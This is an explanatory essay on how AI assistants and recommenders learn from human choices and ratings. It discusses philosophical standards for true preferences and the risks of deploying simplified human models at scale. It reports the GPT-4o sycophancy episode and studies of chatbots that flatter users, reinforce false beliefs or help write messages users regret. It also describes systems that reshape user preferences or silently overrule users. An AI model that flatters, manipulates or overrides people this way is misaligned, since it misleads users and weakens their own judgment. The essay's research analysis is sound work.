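In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

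OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A modest change in the weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but the flattering answer scores 0.3 higher on user ratings. The honest answer wins as long as the ratings have less than 40% of the total weight, and above that, training favours the flattering one.

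OpenAI also had a chance to catch the problem before release. It tried the new model on a small number of users and got good results on their ratings, their preferences between models and how they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on much the same momentary reactions as the new training signal, so it was poorly suited to finding errors the signal had caused.

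The case shows that a large company can make this mistake with a live product, but it does not show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish measurements of each change's effect. It calls its explanation an early assessment.

### Ratings and regret on Claude.ai

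The best evidence on how people rate harmful conversations comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments or act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential". The most common severe form appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

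The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values. Negative feedback therefore seems to depend on people noticing the harm, since someone who still believes a false theory has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

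Some of the regret closely resembles the case of the angry email. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude wrote or helped them write. They often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". If an assistant sent such messages itself, users would lose the chance to read the draft and reconsider.

The classifier found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues regard such figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. But rates this low are also sensitive to classification errors. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered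 "mild" would pass it in all but severe cases.

The high ratings don't prove that people preferred the risky answers either. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may simply rate generously.

Training on human preferences also doesn't necessarily reproduce the bias in the thumbs data. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. This fits OpenAI's account that a broader reward signal had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. However, a reward model that neither favours nor penalises disempowering answers won't make them less common.

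### Trials of flattering chatbots

Usage data can't show whether flattery causes later harm, because people choose what to discuss and how to discuss it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a randomised trial of 1,364 Americans. For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

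People with the agreeable chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with either of the other two. They also felt better afterwards. Over the three weeks, though, they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

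A company that collected ratings after each conversation would have chosen the agreeable chatbot and missed the decline in social satisfaction. But that decline was small, and the researchers had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure rather than a main test. They suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot came close to making them feel as understood as their friends and family did. The data fit this explanation, but the trial did not vary that feeling separately. Lower satisfaction is also not the same as regret, and some participants might have accepted the decline if they had known about it.

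*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports more immediate effects. People who received sycophantic answers rated them more highly and were more willing to use the AI again. They also felt more certain that they were right and were less willing to repair a conflict. The study measured stated intentions, so it doesn't show how many people would have apologised. In another study, of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one and found no increase in blame towards the other person. The two findings are compatible, since someone can feel more justified without thinking worse of the other person, but they suggest that whether researchers find harm depends on what they measure.

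### Better signals

Designers could collect evidence that depends less on people's momentary state. Time limits have the strongest experimental support of any remedy, but most phones let people override the built-in limits immediately. In the 2020 experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. Allcott and colleagues are studying whether a short wait lets temptation pass while still allowing people to change their plans. Such delays might also help a preference learner, because a request that someone still makes after 20 minutes is probably better evidence of what they want than one made immediately.

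Platforms can also ask people directly, but Milli and colleagues note that few users answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to learn which kinds of posts people click on more than they want to, then correcting the ranking for everyone. Where there is no survey, they suggest comparing a hasty behaviour, such as lingering on a post, with a more deliberate one, such as commenting. If the hasty behaviour shows more bias, a designer could extrapolate to what people would choose with still more thought. They have not tested either method, and the second assumes that bias keeps shrinking predictably as people deliberate more.

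Some services already record both plans and choices. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues give the example of Netflix users who add highbrow films to their watch lists but stream lowbrow ones. The paper recommends combining such signals rather than replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they like. A watch list may also include films that someone would like to be seen enjoying, or that they never feel like watching.

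Return visits are an attractive measure because platforms already record them, and Milli and colleagues cite a recommender system that uses them to estimate longer-term value. But the 2020 experiment found that using social media creates a habit, and sycophantic answers made people more willing to return to the AI that gave them. A high return rate can therefore result from satisfaction, habit or flattery. This weakens the case for tracking how many people come back, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan suggest platforms do, based on their model of moreish content.

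Delayed ratings would probably catch more of the messages that people regret sending. They would help less with false beliefs, which users may still hold when the survey arrives. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in its announcement how it would measure this or how well the change worked.

### Poor models and commercial incentives

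A company may show people content they regret viewing, either because it misunderstands what they want or because it profits from their attention. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) points out that social media platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, which rewards them for keeping people on the site. More accurate models of people would not remove that incentive alone, and might help a company find content that people can't resist.

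Good intentions are not enough either. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry whose maker earns money only if customers are happy with it in the long run. The pantry orders ever larger bags of Doritos for an owner who can't resist them, and the maker loses a satisfied customer. Morewedge and colleagues add that algorithms at non-profit organisations and governments also fall short, so profit can't be the only cause.

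The film experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the data. The researchers had no advertising to sell and trained both programs in the same way, but the program trained on hurried choices was more biased. This suggests that a poor human model can do harm without any commercial motive, although the results are still uncertain.

The studies of commercial products can't show whether a company mistook engagement for satisfaction or knew the difference and preferred engagement. Twitter's ranking would look the same in either case. The time-limit experiment measures overuse without identifying why the apps encourage it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms, but the verdict doesn't divide the harm between the two causes.

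OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update suggests that the company did not want such a flattering model once it recognised the problem. But the company also faced a risk to its reputation, and the early results that favoured the update included how much people used the model. A clearer test would be whether a company removes a popular feature when it has reliable evidence that the feature leaves users worse off, and removing it reduces revenue.

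## Which choices express what a person values

To judge that a feature leaves its users worse off, a company needs a standard for what is good for them. The designer of a human model needs one too as soon as the model treats some choices as errors, because behaviour alone fits many combinations of wants and mistakes. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, and three cases show how they differ:

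- The diner from earlier examples plans on fruit at noon, eats cake late in the evening and regrets it at breakfast.
- An employee receives a curt email, sends a sharp reply while angry and wishes the next day that they hadn't.
- Someone who budgets $50 a month for charity hears a neighbour describe losing everything in a fire, and hands over $300. Going through the accounts the next morning, they think it was too much.

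In each case a calm judgment conflicts with a choice made in the moment. Many people would side with the calm judgment about the cake but hesitate to do so about the gift.

### Deferring to every choice

Standard welfare economics uses revealed preference to judge what is good for people as well as to predict what they do. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, sets out its premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgments, and we choose in order to benefit ourselves. The approach is appealing in practice because nobody can measure whether Norma, Bernheim's invented diner, is better off with a salad than with a sandwich, but we can find out which she would choose. It also has a principled basis, which is that Norma's life is her own and only she knows how it feels.

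By this standard, the cake, the reply and the gift were each the right choice when the person made it. A preference learner would record every choice with its circumstances and treat fruit at noon and cake at the table as separate wants.

Some choices are very hard to interpret as expressing what a person values. Bernheim repeats an example from his work with Antonio Rangel on addiction, in which American visitors to Britain step in front of traffic because they have looked only to the left. They don't look left because they enjoy it, and they would probably thank someone who pulled them back.

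Bernheim argues that asking people how happy they are is usually worse than watching what they choose. At a party, Norma says she would be happier with wine but takes a soda because she has to drive home. A system that relied on her answer would give her wine. A broader question, such as one about "life satisfaction", covers more of what she cares about, but the wording still influences how much weight she gives to each part. When she chooses a drink, she weighs everything for the same purpose as an assistant choosing on her behalf. This is a good argument for learning from choices rather than ratings, provided that the person understands the options.

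### Calm and informed preference

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. This is the classic version of the reflective-preference standard. Under it, a person's true preferences are to eat fruit rather than cake and not to send the angry reply. A learner using this standard would record the judgments people make when they have the facts and time to think, and would give little weight to the rest.

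The gift is a harder case because the giver is calmer while going over the accounts, but probably understood the neighbour's situation more fully while listening to her. Harsanyi's definition doesn't settle which state of mind is more conducive to rational choice. A designer who assumes that it is always the calmer one has already decided that the gift doesn't express what the giver values.

Harsanyi also argued that morality should disregard preferences that come from sadism, resentment and similar motives. If the employee still wants to hurt the colleague after a week's reflection, Harsanyi would give that wish no weight. Bernheim prefers to measure well-being without such moral judgments. The designer of an email assistant would have to choose between these two approaches.

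### Endorsed desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving, while a willing addict is content to act on it. Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than welfare, but his distinction suggests the standard of counting the desires that people want to be moved by.

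Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, describes a case that fits this standard. Mary, who is close to being diabetic, takes two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and is ashamed of it the next morning. She knew what she was eating, so there is no false belief to correct. On both days she thought it was better to refuse, and she regards that view as the one that expresses who she is. Hausman adds that she may be wrong about herself and could be "a repressed epicure" who has never shaken off an ascetic upbringing.

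People don't always endorse their calm judgment over their emotional one. An employee who has put up with insults for years may be glad that anger finally moved them to answer one. The giver may think $300 was too much for one month and still want to be someone who can be moved by a neighbour's trouble. To apply this standard, a learner would have to ask people about their urges as well as their options, in the spirit of *Learning (meta-)preferences*.

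The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why that desire should have more authority than the others. Mary's wish to be free of her sweet tooth might itself be a passing mood.

### Discarding only mistaken choices

A more cautious standard counts people's choices as evidence of what they value unless there is evidence of a specific error. In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel propose ranking option A above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. Where the remaining choices conflict, the options are left unranked. If someone values an object at $3 in one situation and $5 in another, and neither valuation is mistaken, we can say only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

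This requires a definition of error. In a later paper, Bernheim calls a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information they had, and would choose differently without the misunderstanding. Defining a mistake as a choice that goes against the person's true preferences would be circular, since we want to learn those preferences from choices that aren't mistaken. Suppose Norma takes a yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, but it contains pears. If she would have taken the red box of apples after looking again, the choice was a mistake under Bernheim's definition. If she only says afterwards that she would have been happier with apples, we can't tell whether she misremembered or changed her mind.

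The test can work without any theory of how people choose. One investment puts $10 into an account that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 in 15 days. They are worth almost exactly the same. Someone who would pay $12 for the first and $18 for the second, and who fails a quiz on compound interest, has probably misunderstood the first, so only the $18 should count as evidence of what they value.

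The diner, however, understands cake well. If they would pay $4 extra for cake at the table and $2 extra for fruit at noon, a learner could record only that cake is worth between $2 less and $4 more than fruit. The angry reply is a mistake if the employee misread the email. It may also be a mistake if they wrongly expected to feel fine about it the next day, since Bernheim accepts that people can misjudge how an outcome will make them feel. The gift is a mistake if the giver forgot that the rent was due.

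Bernheim also guards against inventing biases. Suppose an economist claims that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it but orders other dishes out of habit. If no change of setting ever leads Norman to order salad, there is no good reason to believe the economist.

A preference learner couldn't apply the rule literally, because one random slip would break it. If an option is better by 1 and β = 3, a person has a 99% chance of choosing the worse one at least once in 100 choices. The learner would have to estimate how often the person chooses each option in each situation, then keep only the rankings that hold in every situation. Its designer would also have to decide which circumstances don't affect what the person gets. Bernheim and Rangel call these "ancillary conditions". The time someone orders lunch looks like one, unless the person enjoys deciding at the last minute.

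| Standard | Cake | Angry reply | $300 gift | What a learner records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice counts | Cake at the table, fruit at noon | Send it | Give $300 | All choices, with their circumstances |
| Calm and informed preference | Fruit | Don't send it | Unclear, since the calmer state may be the less informed one | Judgments made with the facts and time to think |
| Endorsed desire | Fruit, if the diner disowns the craving | Depends on whether the employee stands by the anger | Depends on whether the giver wants to be moved | What people say about their own urges |
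| Choices without error | No ranking | Don't send it if the employee misunderstood something, otherwise no ranking | No ranking, unless the giver misunderstood something | Choices, evidence of what the person understood, and a range where choices conflict |

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the way economists usually correct choices for bias, which is to treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. This assumes that error-free reasoning would give the same answer in every context. In effect, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists study the shell, but nobody has described the reasoning that the agent inside is supposed to use to form its preferences.

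Evidence that people choose inconsistently doesn't show which of their choices express what they value. When people who own a mug put a much higher price on it than people who don't, the gap doesn't show that the owners' price is too high rather than that the other price is too low. Similarly, the snack experiment doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the rational choice.

Infante and colleagues then imagine someone with no failings of reasoning. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is identical to Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find that these facts don't determine which is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and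 he breaks no rule of reasoning if he acts on that feeling. So his choices may depend on the display too, and they can't reveal a hidden preference of Joe's. Requiring a rational person to always have a settled preference would only force SuperReasoner to make one up.

This is a serious problem for the two-system models, which give System 2 a complete and consistent set of wants. Infante and colleagues think such models may be reasonable for people who repeatedly try and fail to give up drugs, but they are more doubtful about applying them to everyday inconsistency. The slow, deliberate system probably evolved later, to help the automatic one with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason why it should be able to make all of a person's choices alone.

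The objection also applies to the common preference-learning method of fitting a model that includes a bias and then removing the bias. An assistant uses this method if it estimates a gym member's rewards with hyperbolic discounting and then adds them up undiscounted. Infante and colleagues criticise a medical version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, in which a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey were inconsistent. Their method fits a model in which people give distorted weights to probabilities, then replaces those weights with the true probabilities.

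Treating the distorted weights as an error of belief would make sense if patients had false beliefs about the odds. But people make choices that fit these weights even when an experimenter has told them the exact probabilities and they believe them. Many would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would also take a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow both preferences. The distorted weights can explain them, because the step from 99% to certainty feels larger than the step from 10% to 11%.

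### Replies to the objection

One reply is that we can often see what matters to someone without looking for an agent inside them. Hausman had argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then he prefers fruit. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden respond by describing a Joe who cares about his health and appearance but also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit if he had brought too little money for cake to the cafeteria. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

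In a 2022 paper, Hausman concedes this point against Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* popularized this kind of correction. He proposes judging choices by rules of thumb about what is good for most people. Fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good, and mousse has no other generally important advantage. He argues that these rules are enough to justify putting the fruit at the front of the counter, with the mousse still within reach. A designer could build such rules into an assistant, but they aren't evidence about what Mary wants. They also cover a limited range of choices. "Wait until morning" is sensible advice about angry emails, but no comparable rule settles how much to give a neighbour after a fire.

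Bernheim replies that a theory of mistakes doesn't need true preferences, which he doubts exist. A person may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite, but have no overall level of well-being until a choice or a question makes them add these feelings up. His test for mistakes requires only that the person misunderstood something. This avoids most of the objection but leaves the diner's case unresolved.

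*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms of the field. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that most work in the field still relies on the idea of an inner rational agent. Thoma (2021) argues that the field needs to rethink its normative foundations for its accounts to be even minimally plausible.

One could also define corrected preferences as the result of the smallest change that makes a person's attitudes consistent. This definition requires no claim about hidden reasoning. But the diner could become consistent by giving up either cake or the plan to eat fruit, and neither change is obviously smaller.

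Infante and colleagues leave designers a more modest option, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment has to assign one home to a person who has two, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. Similarly, a doctor or an assistant could make a person's inconsistent choices consistent to get a usable model. This seems the right way to describe most bias correction in preference learning. A designer may have good reasons to remove the discounting, but doing so is a decision about which of the person's conflicting preferences to favour rather than a discovery about the person.

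### Planning ahead and choosing in the moment

Economists who model impulsive choice often judge outcomes by what people want when they choose well in advance. Bernheim points out that the mathematics doesn't require this, since the same equations fit someone who finds happiness by living in the moment and thinks too much when making plans. People near death tend to regret working too hard, and he wonders whether economists who favour the long view are "successful workaholics" who think everyone should be like them. He does accept that addiction is a disorder, but he bases this on separate evidence that addictive drugs make the brain exaggerate the link between a cue and the reward that follows, and that evidence doesn't apply to every change of mind.

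Going by what a person chooses in most situations doesn't settle the matter either. The diner may prefer fruit the day before, at noon and at breakfast, but Bernheim notes that agreement between two ways of choosing doesn't make a third one wrong. People also pay to restrict their own later choices, as the users who set limits on their social media did, but this doesn't help much because the planner sets the limits.

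Planners also make factual mistakes. Because of projection bias, someone who chooses tomorrow's fruit after lunch may misjudge how disappointing they will find it. Under Bernheim's definition, such mistakes could disqualify some plans, just as they disqualify some angry emails.

A plan is better evidence of what a person values when the later choice isn't a response to new information. The diner learns little about cake by sitting down in front of it. The giver, however, set the budget before the fire, so the budget didn't account for it. The email also gave the employee new information, but the employee can judge it again the next morning. A learner should therefore record what the person knew at each point as well as how far ahead they were choosing.

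### Emotions as judgments of value

Martha Nussbaum's *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) argues that emotions are judgments about what matters to our own lives. Grief is the judgment that a person of great importance to us is gone, and anger is the judgment that another person has wrongly damaged something we care about. If this is right, the employee's anger is a judgment that may be true or false, not noise on top of their real preferences. If the colleague dismissed a month of careful work, the anger may be more accurate than the next day's wish to keep the peace. But if the colleague was just typing in a hurry before a flight, the anger is mistaken, and learning about the flight should remove it.

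The giver's compassion similarly involves judging that the neighbour's loss is serious, that she didn't deserve it, and that what happens to her matters. Nussbaum distinguishes emotions from bodily appetites, so a craving for cake doesn't express what a person values in the same way. On this view, a learner should record what a feeling is about and what the person believed, because a label such as "angry" leaves out this information.

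A problem for the theory is that it implies that people who are terrified of flying but sincerely believe the plane is safe hold two contradictory judgments. Even a correct judgment of value doesn't settle how to act on it. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Nussbaum argues that anger usually includes a wish for payback, and that payback doesn't restore what the angry person has lost. A learner could therefore take the sharp reply as good evidence that the employee wants respect, but weak evidence that they want the colleague to suffer.

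### When the impulse is more rational

Nomy Arpaly's *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000) challenges the assumption that people who act against their considered view are irrational. Her example is Emily, who has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she becomes restless and sad. The work doesn't use her talents, and the students who thrive there are very different from her. She notices this but doesn't consider it when she deliberates, and keeps concluding she should stay. One day she quits on an impulse and calls herself lazy. Years later, happy in another job, she sees she had good reasons to leave.

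Emily's feelings responded to facts that she ignored when deliberating, so by her own values quitting was more rational than staying. A learner that trusted only calm judgments would have recorded that she wanted to be a chemist. The giver may be in the same position as Emily. Their belief that they ought to keep to the budget could come from a rule they have never examined, while the impulse responded to how badly the neighbour needed help.

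The argument doesn't show that impulses are usually right. A lazy student might feel the same relief as Emily and tell the same story later. The two would differ in what caused the impulse, which a record of choices doesn't contain. To tell them apart, a designer would need to know what Emily had noticed, for instance from her complaints over the year, and whether her mood changed in response.

Some states, such as tiredness, clearly add noise to a person's choices. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm trained on those diagnoses should correct for tiredness, because it isn't a judgment about the X-ray. But Kleinberg et al. also note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting.

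Whether to discount a feeling therefore depends on what produced it. Anger at the colleague's email may carry information about the colleague, but anger left over from a bad commute doesn't, even if it feels identical and leads to the same reply. Hunger at four o'clock is relevant to what someone should eat then, but not to what they should eat next week.

### The reasons behind preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI systems should aim at people's preferences at all, however carefully a designer selects them. It argues that people construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, and that a reward function leaves these out. The giver handed over $300 because the neighbour had lost everything. If her insurer pays in full next week, that reason disappears, but a system that had recorded only a preference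 for giving her money would have no basis for stopping.

A single reward function also hides conflicts between values. Suppose cake scores 3 points higher than fruit on enjoyment and 2 points lower on health. If Joe weights the two equally in the cafeteria, cake wins by 0.5. If he gives health 70% of the weight in front of the mirror, fruit wins by 0.5. A reward function for desserts has to fix these weights, even though Joe has never settled on any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping the values separate, or using ranges, so that a system can represent two options as unranked. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to measure everything on one scale.

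Because preferences change over time and with context, they propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant might help write the angry email and offer to hold it until morning, without first deciding which of the employee's preferences are the real ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research agenda rather than a tested method. A learner would have to record people's reasons alongside their choices, but Wu's swapped answers showed that people's accounts of their reasons can be unreliable. The people who negotiate the standards would also still have to agree on what a good assistant does when someone who asked for fruit at noon asks for cake at night.

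## Whether simplified human models may be widely deployed

Companies already run systems that act on simplified human models, although philosophers still disagree about which choices express what people value. The largest of these systems serve more than a billion people. Critics usually raise one of four objections: the model may be too inaccurate for what is at stake, it may be wrong about everyone in the same way, it may change the people it describes, or using it may be disrespectful to them. A person could accept one of these objections and reject the rest, so each needs its own reply.

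### How accurate the model has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. That decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

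A preference learner accepts a hypothesis whenever it acts on an estimate of what someone wants. If acting brings a benefit B when the estimate is right and a harm H when it is wrong, acting is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above H/(H + B). If serving cake unasked would please a diner who wanted it about as much as it would annoy one who wanted fruit, H is about equal to B, and the system needs to be only about 50% sure. Sending a sharp reply unasked might save the employee a minute (B = 1) but could ruin a working relationship (H = 99), so the system needs to be 99% sure. The same human model could therefore be accurate enough for choosing dessert but far too inaccurate for sending the email.

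Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that the problem starts before the final decision. She examined studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists looking at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classifying a borderline slide means choosing which kind of mistake to risk. A designer who fixes β at 1, or who treats a click at two in the morning like any other click, makes the same sort of choice, and the system's probabilities don't show it. The meal planner from earlier examples can assign a 99% probability to the diner wanting cake only because its designer ruled out systematic error at the start.

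Richard Jeffrey gave the classic reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A preference learner could likewise pass on a range of estimates. This helps when a person makes the final decision, but a feed has to choose what to show. In either case, the probabilities still depend on the human model.

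A more practical reply is that doing nothing also has a downside, the lost benefit, which the formula already counts. People who would enjoy a music recommender shouldn't have to wait for a complete theory of regret. I think neither reply defeats Rudner's argument, but the argument supports different standards for different uses and gives no reason to ban simple models in general. It also requires someone to estimate H, and a designer who has misread what people want will probably misjudge the harm too, for example by treating an extra hour of scrolling as harmless because they count scrolling as enjoyment.

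### One model for a billion people

A system that misreads 1% of a billion users gets ten million people wrong. Serving as many people would take five million advisers with 200 clients each, and at the same error rate each adviser would misread two clients, which also adds up to ten million. The number of mistakes therefore doesn't distinguish the system from the advisers.

A shared model's mistakes, however, are correlated. If the advisers err independently, their total will almost certainly fall within 10,000 of ten million. With a single model, the total depends on whether its assumptions are right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they do no harm and a 10% chance that they lead it to misread one user in ten. The expected total is still ten million, but the actual total is either zero or 100 million. That gamble is worse than a near-certain ten million if the harm grows faster than the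 number of people affected. The harm from angrier political news might grow this way, since people also have to live with everyone else's anger.

A second opinion also can't correct a shared mistake. If two advisers each misread 1 client in 100 and err independently, the chance that both misread the same client is 1 in 10,000, but if both rely on the same model, it is still 1 in 100. The mistakes also affect the same kind of person each time. A model that ignores self-control problems fails the heaviest social media users on every app that adopts it.

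A point in favour of shared models is that their errors are easier to find and fix. If a model misreads ten million people in the same way, a survey should show the pattern, and one update can help all of them. Nobody would audit the same number of errors if they were spread across five million offices, with two misread clients in each. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But users' ratings had favoured that update, so a company also has to look for errors in data that its model doesn't already fit. Human advisers' errors aren't fully independent either, since many advisers learned the same rules from the same textbooks.

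Scale does change what a company can foresee. An adviser who misreads 1% of clients has a 13% chance of misreading none of 200, and can reasonably hope for that outcome. A company that misreads users at the same rate knows that it will misread millions of its billion users. Carmakers also know that some of their cars will be in accidents. We let them sell cars, but expect them to look for defects and recall faulty models. The scale argument supports similar duties for preference learning, along with gradual releases and competing models. It doesn't show that a model acceptable for one adviser becomes unacceptable once a billion people use it.

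### Systems that change what people want

People often come to like what they get used to doing. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022) argues that a recommender can therefore change its users' preferences by steering their behaviour, then learn from the changed behaviour and steer them further. In the paper's framework, preferences also depend on people's surroundings and on what they find easy to do, both of which an app's designer can partly control.

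This undermines the usual test of a human model, which is whether it predicts behaviour. Suppose a meal planner assumes that the diner always wants cake and serves it every evening. At first, the diner would choose cake on 70% of evenings if asked. Each month, habit closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%. After a year, the diner would choose cake on 92% of evenings, and the planner's error rate has dropped from 30% to 8% even though its model is as crude as before. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues openly trained people to answer as a model assumed, but here the training is an unintended side effect.

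How often this happens is uncertain. Franklin and colleagues call for a new field of research but do not measure the effect. The 2020 payment experiment showed that using social media builds a habit, while the feed experiments that Milli and colleagues cite found no significant effect on political polarisation over three months. Some wants probably change much faster than others.

Changing what someone wants can be acceptable, as when a teacher or friend helps them learn to like opera. Franklin and colleagues agree, and they distinguish permissible change from manipulation partly by people's preferences about what they want and how they come to want it. Someone might be happy to become a keen runner but object to an app that used hidden tricks to make them one. Franklin and colleagues draw on an account in which learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, but subliminal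 influence and induced addiction are not. People who change by learning can understand why they have their new preferences.

A year with the system might change those judgments too, so a designer would need to ask for them beforehand. Keeping a randomly chosen group of people off the system would give another comparison. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) advises against continuing to train a reward function on data from the system's own operation, because the system could then manipulate the training. However, a frozen reward function can't follow changes that people are happy with. A simple model may still be permissible despite these problems, but a company can't defend it by how well it predicts the people who have been using it.

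### Managing people and overruling them

A person can have a complaint even when the system gets everything right. Suppose an email assistant detects that an employee is angry and holds their sharp reply until morning without telling them, and the employee is later relieved that it was never sent. The assistant still steered the employee without giving a reason, and it overruled a decision that was the employee's to make.

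The first of these wrongs resembles what P. F. Strawson described in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We usually treat others as people we can argue with, thank or resent. Sometimes we instead take what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat a person as a problem to manage. Strawson thought that everyone does this at times, often for good reasons, but that we could hardly live with other people if we always did it.

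The second wrong is paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allowed a passer-by to seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the person knows the bridge may give way and wants to cross anyway, Mill thought others should usually only warn them. By that test, the assistant may hold the reply if the employee has misread the colleague's email. If the employee has understood the email and is furious, the assistant may suggest waiting but should send the reply when told to.

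Paternalism is a stronger objection to detailed human models than to simple ones. The Boltzmann model treats a person's repeated choices as evidence of what they want, so a system that relies on it has no grounds to overrule those choices. A system has such grounds only if its model separates impulses from wants, and the person may reject that separation. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

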